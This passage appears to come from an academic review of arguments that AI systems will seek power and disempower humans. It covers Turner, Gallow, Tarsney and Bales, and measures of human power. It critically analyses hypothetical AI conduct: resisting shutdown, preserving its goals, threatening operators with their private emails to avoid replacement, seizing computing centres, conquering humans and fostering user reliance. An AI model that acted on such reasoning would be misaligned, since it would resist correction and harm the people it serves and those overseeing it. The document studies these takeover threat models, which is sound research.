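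The objection succeeds against the theorem, because the count gives no reason to think that a carefully trained system will resist shutdown. But it doesn't show that trained systems will be safe, since Thorstad's example gives only limited reason to think that such a system won't resist. Tests of how trained systems generalise to new situations would be more informative than either the count or the example.

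### The theorems on the two tests

Turner and colleagues proved mathematically that most reward functions favour keeping options open. The power-seeking premise is about AI systems, however, and the doubts about training and about the division into states apply to the step from reward functions to systems. Tarsney, whose own results about decision trees use a closely related definition of power, thinks theorems that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to instrumental convergence as Bostrom stated it. A looser claim, that many goals which training might produce would give a system some reason to stay switched on, remains quite plausible, but it was plausible before the theorems too. The theorems add a precise account of conditions under which it holds, such as patience and a shutdown state that offers fewer possibilities than the alternatives.

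The proved claim fails the strength test in the same way as the claim about goal-robust power. Thorstad observes that the theorems are just as compatible with an agent that seeks the best position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Keeping options open can even protect things people value. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately would remove options, so optimal policies tend to leave it intact.

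An argument from Turner's theorems to human disempowerment requires two more premises: that people cannot overcome AI systems' resistance, and that losing to these systems means losing control of society as a whole. Much the same premises are required to argue for disempowerment from the claim that widely used AI systems will resist replacement. Both may be true of future AI systems, but a model with a single agent cannot support them because it contains nobody for the agent to disempower.

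## Power as control over the probabilities of outcomes

Turner's theorems concern agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. Gallow drops that assumption and asks what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He finds a few mild tendencies but thinks none amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense. Tarsney answers that power is a convergent goal if we define it as control over the probabilities of outcomes, but he also proves that no definition of this kind can predict every choice.

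### An agent with randomly drawn desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who picks the act with the highest expected utility. Her desires assign a number to every "world", meaning every complete way that things might turn out. Gallow draws these numbers at random under three conditions. Every world's number has the same expected value. Each number is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. And the numbers are independent, so learning some of them doesn't help predict the others.

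Gallow calls an act convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. This is a low bar, because a convergent act can still be very unlikely. For example, someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

In a single choice between two acts, no act clears even this bar. Gallow proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first act as the second, whatever the acts do. Biases appear only when she has at least three options or will face more choices later, and he finds three of them:

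- Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further results. If her liking for every result follows the same bell curve, she picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. A coin toss averages two likings, so its value tends to lie nearer the middle and is less often the highest of the three.
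- She favours acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she waits.
- In many decisions, she favours keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between results *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, while changing them gives her only one. If each of these three worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

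The third finding partly confirms Bostrom's claim about final goals, but it has exceptions. For example, if Sia wanted to press a button that would change her desires, she would press it anyway. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation assumes that Sia judges a change in her desires by the desires she had beforehand, so anyone who rejects that standard can also reject the 2/3.

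### What Gallow does not find

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or more resources. Improving her reasoning may even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee what she will choose afterwards. A plan to eliminate humanity could also leave more to chance, since its results would depend on how people responded.

The bias towards more choices does not keep Sia from risking her life either. Gallow describes a game in which she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds she has eleven plans, because she can take the safe option in any round or never take it. Ten of the eleven begin with pulling the trigger, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of the plans, she will probably play.

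This example depends heavily on the random draw. In it, surviving after one round and surviving after six are separate worlds, and Sia may like them to very different degrees. As in Thorstad's Dreamland, the extra options differ in ways that few useful agents would care about.

The random draw also makes it hard to find a bias towards resources. Suppose Sia could prove a theorem with rented computers or without them. Gallow counts these as different worlds, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the other, so a better chance of a proof need not make renting more attractive to her. He distinguishes worlds this finely because a real agent may care about how it spends its time as well as what it achieves. Sia might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to repurpose humanity's atoms. That is fair, but an agent that people built to prove theorems would probably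 care much more about getting the proof than about which computers it used.

Gallow also warns against definitions that make it a tautology that power is useful. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful whatever your ends are. But birthday candles you could have without giving anything up are useful in much the same sense, and nobody infers that superintelligent machines will devote themselves to collecting candles. On this definition, we also cannot say what power would look like for Sia until we know her ends.

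### Lotteries and random agents

Under Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider set of "lotteries" from the first. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. This definition does not depend on the agent's particular goals. Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and which ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach, so each strategy produces a lottery.

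Suppose an AI agent's project will produce only one of three outcomes, a proof, a drug or a trading profit. The agent can concentrate on any one of them, which gives that outcome a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. With extra computers, those chances would be 80% and 10%. The computers give the agent more power because it can make any of the three outcomes more likely than before. It could still produce the original probabilities by choosing its focus partly at random.

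To express complete ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney defines a random agent. This is an agent that maximizes expected utility, picks at random between equally good options, and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: if we swap the utilities of any outcomes, the resulting function is as likely as the original.
- Regularity: every range of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's own.
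- Non-uniformity: the agent is certain, or as good as certain, to prefer some outcomes to others.

Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. Nearly all the agents drawn might therefore like almost every outcome, or nearly all might like hardly any.

He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Each is about a choice between two options, one of which ranks higher by some measure such as power:

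- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 1.

To earn a grade, a ranking must make correct predictions for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "a wider set of lotteries" and proves which grade applies to each. Two of the definitions let us permute, or relabel, the outcomes before comparing the sets.

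| Relation | When one position gives more power than another | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers every lottery that the other offers, with room to shift a little probability in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

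The extra computers are a case of interiority. The agent can now take any lottery it could reach before and move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So every agent that is not indifferent between all three outcomes will choose the computers. It will also accept some risk to get them. If its utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, the computers raise its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85, so it would take them even if the attempt carried a 26% risk of leaving it with its worst outcome.

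Inclusion is less predictive. Suppose one position gives a 60% chance of a proof, 20% of a drug and 20% of a profit. A second position offers a choice between that lottery and one with the chances of a proof and a drug swapped. An agent that prefers drugs to proofs will choose the second position. An agent that prefers proofs would get the same lottery from either, so it picks at random. If half the agents prefer drugs and half prefer proofs, they will choose the second position three quarters of the time on average.

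The permuted relations rest on the idea that an agent's power should not depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about. An agent that can guarantee a proof and nothing else has as much power, on this view, as one that can guarantee a drug and nothing else. This lets us compare many more positions, but at some cost to prediction. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up or down:

| | Chance of a proof | Chance of a drug | Chance of a profit |
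|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels "proof" and "drug", the lottery from going up becomes the first lottery from going down. Going down therefore gives more power by permuted inclusion, since it also offers a second lottery. But the second lottery changes nobody's choice, because agents that prefer drugs would go down without it and agents that prefer proofs still go up with it. A random agent is equally likely to go either way.

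Permuted interiority rules out such cases because it requires room to adjust the probabilities in every direction. Suppose that going down also let the agent slightly raise or lower the chance of a profit. Agents that valued proofs and drugs about equally would then go down, since they could pursue a profit if they liked it or avoid one if they didn't. These agents make going down more likely than going up, but not certain, because an agent that greatly preferred proofs would still go up.

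### The disagreement over survival and resources

Tarsney thinks that inclusion and interiority partly vindicate the familiar list of convergent goals. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery. If it had survived, it could have produced that lottery by doing nothing, and it could also have produced many others. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power improve an agent's chances at whatever it attempts, though Tarsney admits that saying they help with every possible end takes quite a bit of idealization.

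This seems to contradict Gallow, who finds no general bias towards survival or resources. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an outcome. Tarsney assumes that an agent can survive and do nothing, leaving the world with the same prospects as if the agent had died. If we describe outcomes as finely as Gallow does, a world with an idle agent differs from a world with a dead one, and the agent may prefer to be dead. Then no lottery is available on both paths, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold. Only the permuted relations could still rank the two options, and they never guarantee a choice.

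Tarsney concedes that if agents can care about their own actions as well as the results, some may have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, and he thinks no goal would then be absolutely convergent. He still expects the weaker grades of convergence to hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. That is a reasonable way to model ignorance, but developers who try to train such an aversion into their systems know something about those systems.

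### Why no ranking covers every choice

Inclusion and interiority rarely apply to real choices, because most choices involve trade-offs. Becoming president, for example, opens up many possibilities but closes off a career in baseball. The permuted relations apply more widely but also leave many pairs of positions unranked. A complete ranking, which could compare any two positions, would be more useful. One candidate Tarsney considers takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to each set, and averages those probabilities.

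He proves that neither this measure nor any other complete ranking can correctly predict every choice unless we know more about the agent's goals. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out one outcome of its choice, which leaves a probability of 1/2 on each of the others, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 on each of the others.

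An easily pleased agent gives two of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. Ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one, so the agent's expected utility is 1. Raising the probability of one good outcome to 3/5 gives it an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it rules out a bad outcome and 3/5 if it raises the probability of the good one.

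| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Tarsney's conditions on a random agent allow some distributions in which almost every agent is close to the first type, and others in which almost every agent is close to the second. Ranking ruling out higher therefore fails for some distributions, ranking raising higher fails for others, and ranking the two equally fails for both kinds, because it implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either option. The averaging measure scores the first option at about 0.69 and the second at 0.65, so its prediction is wrong for hard-to-please agents.

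We can say more if we know something about how agents get their goals. Given these two options, an agent does better to rule out its worst outcome whenever its middle outcome is more than a third of the way up from its worst to its best. If we draw each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 2/3. But that figure comes from an assumption about the agents, and analysing the concept of power could not have supplied it. This counts against predicting the behaviour of AI systems from first principles, and it fits Levinstein and Rushing's view that the link between robust plans and control of resources depends on the details of the goal.

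### Near-absolute power

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent that has it can produce every possible lottery, so no other position can offer higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney thinks absolute power is very unlikely in practice and arguably impossible. But near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would be almost as attractive.

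Suppose the agent in the last example can also raise the probability of any one outcome to 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. A hard-to-please agent would improve its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.98. An easily pleased agent would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it could get by ruling out the bad outcome. If utilities are drawn independently and uniformly, about 98% of agents would prefer this near-absolute power to ruling out an outcome, and all except completely indifferent agents would prefer it to raising an outcome to 3/5. Near-absolute power lets an agent both protect itself against bad outcomes and pursue rare good ones, so its choice depends much less on its particular goals and can be predicted more reliably.

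The easily pleased agent illustrates an exception that Tarsney allows. Near-absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good without it, or one that would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney does not try to calculate how an agent should weigh a small chance of success against the consequences of failure.

The results are less informative about a world that contains many agents of comparable strength, as the human world does now. Even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking more power is usually very risky and can make them lose things they value, such as a quiet private life. An AI agent that seized a computing centre in such a world might gain hardware but lose its customers and the trust of other AI agents. Whether it had more power overall would then depend on what it wanted to do, and Tarsney's relations might not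 rank the two positions.

So instrumental convergence is most predictive for the agents that could do the most damage. That is worrying if one AI system, or a group that acts as one, is likely to become far more capable than everyone else. If abilities remain spread across many companies and countries, each with its own AI systems, the same theorems give much less reason to expect a bid for control. Which scenario is more likely depends on technology and competition, and the theorems have no bearing on it.

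### A pizza order in which everyone has absolute power

Tarsney's definition also allows several agents to have absolute power at once. He imagines a group of people ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them could therefore bring about any possible order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza and nobody is disempowered.

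This is possible because the definition measures what an agent could bring about given how other people would actually respond, and in the example they would give way. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

Whether an agent's power threatens humanity also depends on which outcomes it controls. An agent that could select a proof, a drug or a profit with certainty would have absolute power over its project, but humanity would have lost nothing. To threaten humanity, an agent would need the power to decide matters such as who governs, who controls the food supply and who survives, against people's wishes.

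### Random agents and real AI systems

As for plausibility, the mathematics is sound but applies only to agents with random goals. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or anything close to them. He says they might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power, or values close enough to human ones that any power they gained would be benign. He also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, though he doubts the argument that any sufficiently optimized system must do so.

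Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that arguments that AI systems will seek power in a dangerous way need substantial assumptions about how those systems work and what goals they have. Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but his theorem about rankings supports the same conclusion for any choice involving a trade-off between different kinds of power. When a choice offers near-absolute power at little sacrifice, much weaker assumptions are enough. An agent would quite plausibly accept such an offer if it maximized expected utility, had ambitions that its present position could not satisfy and had no strong objection to taking control. The last condition is the hardest to establish.

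The general claim that AI agents will favour wider sets of lotteries fails the strength test, as earlier versions of the premise did, because an agent that bought extra computing time within its budget would satisfy it. The claim about near-absolute power is much stronger. If an AI system gained near-absolute power over the outcomes that matter most to people, and could use it whether or not they agreed, humans would keep only as much control as the system left them. That would be disempowerment even if the system treated them well. But to conclude that this will happen, we need to add that some system will get a good chance to gain such power, take that chance and succeed. Tarsney's results bear only on whether the system would take the chance, and only if its goals resemble a random draw closely enough.

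## Power over humans and three kinds of disempowerment

One agent can gain power without another losing any, as in Tarsney's pizza example. To find out when humans lose power because an AI system gains it, Bales borrows a distinction from political philosophy between power over other people and the power to do things.

### Power-over and power-to

Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not do. The classic definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which starts with two people giving orders to drivers. A man standing on a street corner commands everyone to drive on the right. They all do so, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most cars usually go straight on.

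Dahl measures this as the probability that someone will do a thing if another party intervenes, minus the probability that they would do it without the intervention. In his example, one of his students has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98. The same measure applies to the replacement case. If the operators would keep the old agent running 5% of the time when it did nothing, and 80% of the time when it threatened to publish their private emails, the agent's power over that decision would be 0.75.

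The measure covers one kind of response at a time, and Dahl sees no satisfying way to combine the results into a total. For example, he can make ten students turn up for a Friday afternoon exam, and the local police can stop about half the people who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks any answer about whether he or the police have more power would be arbitrary. By this standard, the claim "AI systems will gain power over humans" is incomplete until it specifies which humans and which of their actions.

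Power-to is the capacity to bring things about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this conception to Thomas Hobbes and names the political theorists Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss among its modern defenders. For Morriss, power is a potential that its holder may never use. A surgeon still has the power to set broken bones when she is asleep, and she took nothing from anyone else by learning how.

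Philosophers disagree about how power-over relates to power-to. Some, including Amy Allen, treat power-over, the capacity to impose one's will on others, as one kind of power-to. Pitkin thinks they are different concepts. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept, because a person's power to do things also depends on social relations. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that our dependence on one another is an important fact about the world but does not change the concept of an ability. The power-seeking argument could hold on any of these views. Even if power-over is a kind of power-to, though, an AI system that wants more power-to might seek other kinds, just as someone who wants food need not want fish.

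### When power over someone is domination

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales takes an example from Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998). An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and careers. It would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore counts power-over as disempowering only if it is illegitimate, and calls illegitimate power-over domination. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it.

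The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated as soon as someone has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. *Domination* (2018), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on this view a slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them. Promising to be gentle does not reduce the domination, and only outside checks on his power can. An AI system that treated everyone well but could overrule them at any time would also dominate them. Bales thinks this kind of domination would fairly clearly follow if very capable AI systems came to control armies and economies.

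Critics object that Pettit's view makes domination too common to be worth complaining about. A gentle giant could overpower most people he meets, and a roomful of students could drive out their professor. The philosopher Frank Lovett replies that a group dominates someone only if its members have solved the problem of acting together or are about to. This matters for AI because a million copies of one model might coordinate much more easily than a million strangers. Bales sets aside merely potential domination and asks whether AI systems would actively use illegitimate power over people, which is harder to establish.

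### The gap in the simple argument

The simplest case for human disempowerment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So others, probably including humans, will lose power.

Arguments for the first premise usually rely on instrumental convergence. As Bales points out, this is a thesis about power-to, and the second premise is false of power-to. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and gets rich, she can do more than before, and so can the patients she cures.

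The second premise is true if "power" means domination, since domination requires someone to be dominated. But instrumental convergence does not directly show that AI systems will dominate anyone. The argument is therefore invalid if "power" changes meaning between the premises, and if the meaning stays fixed, one premise is false or unsupported. Levinstein and Rushing's concept of resource control power does not remove the ambiguity, because it covers both holding useful materials and directing what people do.

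### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The conclusion is ambiguous as well, and Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could be disempowered.

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Suppose an AI system runs a country's payment network and threatens to freeze the accounts of power station workers unless they keep its data centres supplied.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social ties and finding meaning. AI systems might cover so much farmland with solar panels that many people could no longer feed themselves, even though no AI system ever gave them an order.
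- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and decide everything that happens in it.

Disenfranchisement in this sense happens to humanity as a whole. If a general used AI systems to make himself dictator of the world, he would disempower everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still decide the direction of civilisation. Bales says much of the writing on AI takeover is mainly about disenfranchisement. He also links it to extinction, because many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection.

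Each kind of disempowerment can occur without the others. The power station workers may be well paid and live comfortably, and the hungry farmers may still elect a government that shapes the future. In the Milky Way example, people's daily lives might be better than they are now. Some would deny that this last example is disempowerment at all. Bales leaves the matter partly open, because he thinks the choice of word depends on how bad the outcome would be, which depends partly on whether the AI systems' own civilisation would be good. Anyone who argues from power-seeking to "disempowerment" and then to catastrophe has to say which kind they mean, because the evidence for one may not support another.

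### Power over humans as a means

In one of Bales's two repairs of the simple argument, the control argument, AI systems seek power over humans because it helps them do other things:

1. AI systems will seek power-to and will get a great deal of it.
2. Power over humans would let them use human labour, and would stop humans from switching them off or building rivals.
3. So they will seek power over humans, and will probably get it.
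4. Their goals will not include respect for human flourishing, so they will use this power for their own ends.
5. So they will dominate humans.

Bales assumes the first and fourth claims to see what would follow. Whether domination follows depends on what makes power-over illegitimate. On one view that Allen discusses, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. An AI system that hired people purely to serve its own goal would then dominate them, even if it paid them well. On another view, power over people is legitimate if they in fact benefit, so a good wage might make the arrangement legitimate. Bales prefers the stricter view, but it counts as domination some cases that few people would find alarming, such as the many human employers who hire people mainly for their own profit.

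Domination does not by itself lead to the other two kinds of disempowerment. An AI system could remove the threat humans pose by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, and people's daily lives might hardly change. To get from domination to incapacitation or disenfranchisement, Bales usually adds the premise that some AI systems will have broadly scoped goals.

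#### Broadly scoped goals

A broadly scoped goal applies over long periods and on a large scale. For example, a share-trading system might aim to make money, with more always being better and no limits on when or how it does so. A narrowly scoped goal would be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade. Bales takes the idea from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues.

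A system with a broad enough goal might try to extract as much work from people as it could. It might treat even minor human interference as a threat and repress it, which would incapacitate people. It would also have a reason to direct civilisation's resources towards its goal for as long as possible, which would disenfranchise people. The trade adviser would have little reason to do any of this. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals this broad.

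Time and scale are not enough to separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones, though. The theorem-proving agent described at the start needs only one proof by the end of the month. Suppose its chance of success is 99.8%, because people might complain about its electricity use and have it paused. If it could raise the chance to 99.9% by silencing them, without giving anything up, an agent that strictly maximized expected utility would do so. Bales avoids this result by adding in a footnote that systems with narrowly scoped goals give no weight to minuscule changes in probability. This makes scope partly a matter of how hard a system pursues its goal, so a developer who set only modest tasks would meet only part of the condition.

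AI systems with narrow goals could also be dangerous if they worked together. Bales suggests that if seizing control of civilisation were easy enough, a coalition of such systems might sign a binding contract to take control and use it to pursue all their separate goals. He notes that this would require strong assumptions about their power and their ability to coordinate.

#### A middle range of capability

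The control argument also requires AI systems of intermediate ability, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not gain power over humans, and a very strong one might have no use for such power, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from people.

If AI improves fairly steadily, it should pass through this range at some point. But the range may not exist, since any system able to overpower people might already be too capable to need them. Even if it does exist, the domination might be temporary, because AI systems might leave people alone after passing through the range, particularly if their goals were narrow. Premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument requires permanent disempowerment, so the control argument would not establish that premise without a reason to expect the domination to last.

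Uneven abilities would be enough. An AI system could be far better than people at hacking and strategy but still need them to repair power lines. If there were many AI systems of different strengths, it would be more likely that some fell within the range. But those systems might use other AI systems for labour instead of people, or stronger systems might decide what happened to people.

#### Force against trade

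The case for domination is clearest if force is the best way to use human labour and remove human threats. Bales compares AI systems to countries, which sometimes go to war for what other countries produce but often buy it. War harms even the winner, and trade gives both sides something to lose from fighting. An AI system that used force would also invite retaliation. People would have the help of any AI systems they still controlled, and if no single system were dominant, they could ally with some systems against others.

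An example with numbers shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose an AI system wants a country's industrial output, which is worth 100 to it. If it traded, it would keep 60 after paying the workers. Conquest would bring in 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and would cause 10 in damage either way. With an 80% chance of success, conquest is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so the system attacks. If people's own AI systems reduce that chance to 60%, conquest is worth only 50, so the system trades. If it could build its own robots and net 95 without human help, it would do that, because even a certain conquest is worth only 90.

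The premises about capability and force are therefore in tension, because greater AI capability makes conquest more likely to succeed but human labour less useful. Bales raises the possibility that intermediate capability favours trade, because people could still retaliate. But slavery shows that a group can rely on force for generations against people it finds both useful and dangerous. It is reasonable to doubt that force will usually prevail over trade, but not to assume that people's usefulness would protect them.

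AI systems might also disempower people peacefully, through debt, dependence or manipulation. Critics say that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road lending programme give some countries power over others without military force. Bales observes that the argument would then need a more complicated account of which economic relationships disempower people and why.

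### Harm as a side effect

The other repair is the side-effect argument, in which AI systems want power-to but need not want power over humans. People lose out because of how the systems acquire this power or what they do with it.

Acquiring resources does not always deprive others of them. An AI system that invented a better mining technique might increase the supply of metal for everyone. But stealing metal may be easier than mining it, and some resources, such as land, are scarce. Using power also changes the world other people live in. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that someone who cultivates land or poisons a forest decides what later generations will have to live with.

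The side-effect argument applies to incapacitation even without force. Suppose AI systems buy most of the world's farmland for data centres, and every owner sells willingly and gets rich. Food then becomes so expensive that people who never owned land cannot afford to eat.

Broadly scoped goals are again the main added premise. Systems with modest goals will probably have modest needs, though a great many of them together could still use up the world's resources. A system with an unlimited goal might take nearly everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the extreme version, warning that such a system could have another use for the atoms in our bodies. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have goals this broad, and that the warning also depends on other disputable assumptions.

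The side-effect argument does not depend on AI systems having a middle range of capability. A system may take the farmland even if the people who depend on that land have nothing to offer and pose no threat. The control argument becomes weaker as AI systems stop needing people, but the side-effect argument becomes stronger because the systems lose one reason to keep people healthy. In the calculation above, the system that could do without human workers would still need space for its robots. Doubts about the middle range are therefore a good objection to the control argument but a much weaker reason to expect humans to keep their power.

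People can be disenfranchised even if they keep a lot. AI systems might leave Earth to humanity because they care slightly about human welfare. They might also do so for selfish reasons, for example if people had weapons that could survive a first attack and do so much damage that Earth wouldn't be worth taking. Either way, the systems could take the rest of the galaxy.

### Which premises each kind of disempowerment needs

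The table lists what each route requires beyond the assumption that AI systems will gain a great deal of power-to and care little or not at all about human flourishing. Domination as a side effect has no separate row because the control argument already covers a system that uses its new abilities to dominate people.

| Kind of disempowerment and route | Broadly scoped goals | Middle range of capability | Force works better than trade |
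|---|---|---|---|
| Domination, through control of humans | Not needed | Needed | Needed if paid work that benefits people is not domination |
| Incapacitation, through control of humans | Needed in most cases | Needed | Makes it much more likely |
| Disenfranchisement, through control of humans | Needed in most cases | Needed | Makes it more likely, though economic pressure might be enough |
| Incapacitation, as a side effect | Needed, unless very many systems each take a little | Not needed | Not needed |
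| Disenfranchisement, as a side effect | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

This gives two versions of the power-seeking premise. The claim that AI systems will seek power-to does well on the plausibility test, for the reasons that support instrumental convergence. On its own, it fails the strength test, but seeking power-to could lead to incapacitation or disenfranchisement if the systems had broadly scoped goals and were successful enough. The claim that AI systems will seek power over humans is harder to support, because it holds only where people are worth controlling. It also fails the strength test, because even wanting to hire a few electricians would count as seeking power over humans.

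Bales ends with ten claims that people who predict radical disempowerment should defend. Four are about AI systems' goals, three about their ability to gain power, and three about the wider situation, including the middle range and the advantage of force. Not all ten have to be true for radical disempowerment to occur, and it would not be certain even if all ten were true. He considers the case relatively strong given Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but in 2024 he found the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guessed that AI systems would not seek power insatiably, partly because people would act to prevent it.

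### Measures of human power

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to measure how much power people have, which could make claims about disempowerment easier to check. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, given what they know about the AI system's actions and what they expect of other people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines such scores fairly across people and over time into an objective for AI systems. A fall in such a score would indicate a loss of power-to, which is closest to incapacitation.

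Empowerment, an older measure, is the amount of influence a person's actions have over future states, whatever those states are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an AI assistant that maximizes empowerment can give people the wrong kind of control. A panel that reliably produces any of 1,024 patterns of coloured lights gives its user 10 bits of empowerment, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A panel with four buttons, for food, medicine, heating and a telephone call, gives only 2 bits, so the assistant would choose the lights. Power also depends on knowledge. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a remote control for the universe would not give you much power if nobody told you what the buttons did.

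Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, comes closest to Pettit's idea of domination. The model has a person and an AI adviser that can only send messages. The person's power is what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. In each round they follow the advice with probability ε, their current level of reliance, and otherwise do what they would have done without it. Reliance grows with use and fades with disuse:

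next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the person starts with no reliance. They follow the advice 10% of the time after one message and 18.5% after two, and this eventually levels off at two thirds. At that level, if the person always knows the right choice unaided, a hostile adviser could mislead them two times out of three, so they can guarantee the right choice only a third of the time. That figure is the same even if the actual adviser is perfectly honest, just as Pettit's slaves remain dominated under a kind master.

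Oberman also finds that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round can have an incentive to build reliance, even with no other goal. In one worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. This very small example gives some support to Bales's claim that longer-term goals are more dangerous. However, the model is simple in that the person can only follow the advice or ignore it, not use it to form a better plan. A real driver, for example, might guess from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose another route.

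*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's chats with AI assistants. Its measure of "situational disempowerment" concerns outcomes rather than capacities. Privacy restrictions confined the analysis to single transcripts, so reliance that builds up over many sessions, as in Oberman's model, would be hard to detect.

Disenfranchisement is even harder to capture by adding up the power of individuals. A single voter has almost no chance of changing the course of civilisation today, so a voter's score might barely fall if humanity as a whole lost that ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses this collective loss more directly, treating surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic way to regain it. People could delegate many decisions to AI systems without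 meeting this definition, as long as they could still change the systems' objectives and take back their authority.

None of these measures shows what caused a loss of power. Human influence could decline without any AI system seeking power, as Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual disempowerment*, so a falling score would not by itself confirm the power-seeking premise. Investigators would also have to show that AI systems had acted to gain or keep power, and that people would otherwise have kept more of theirs.

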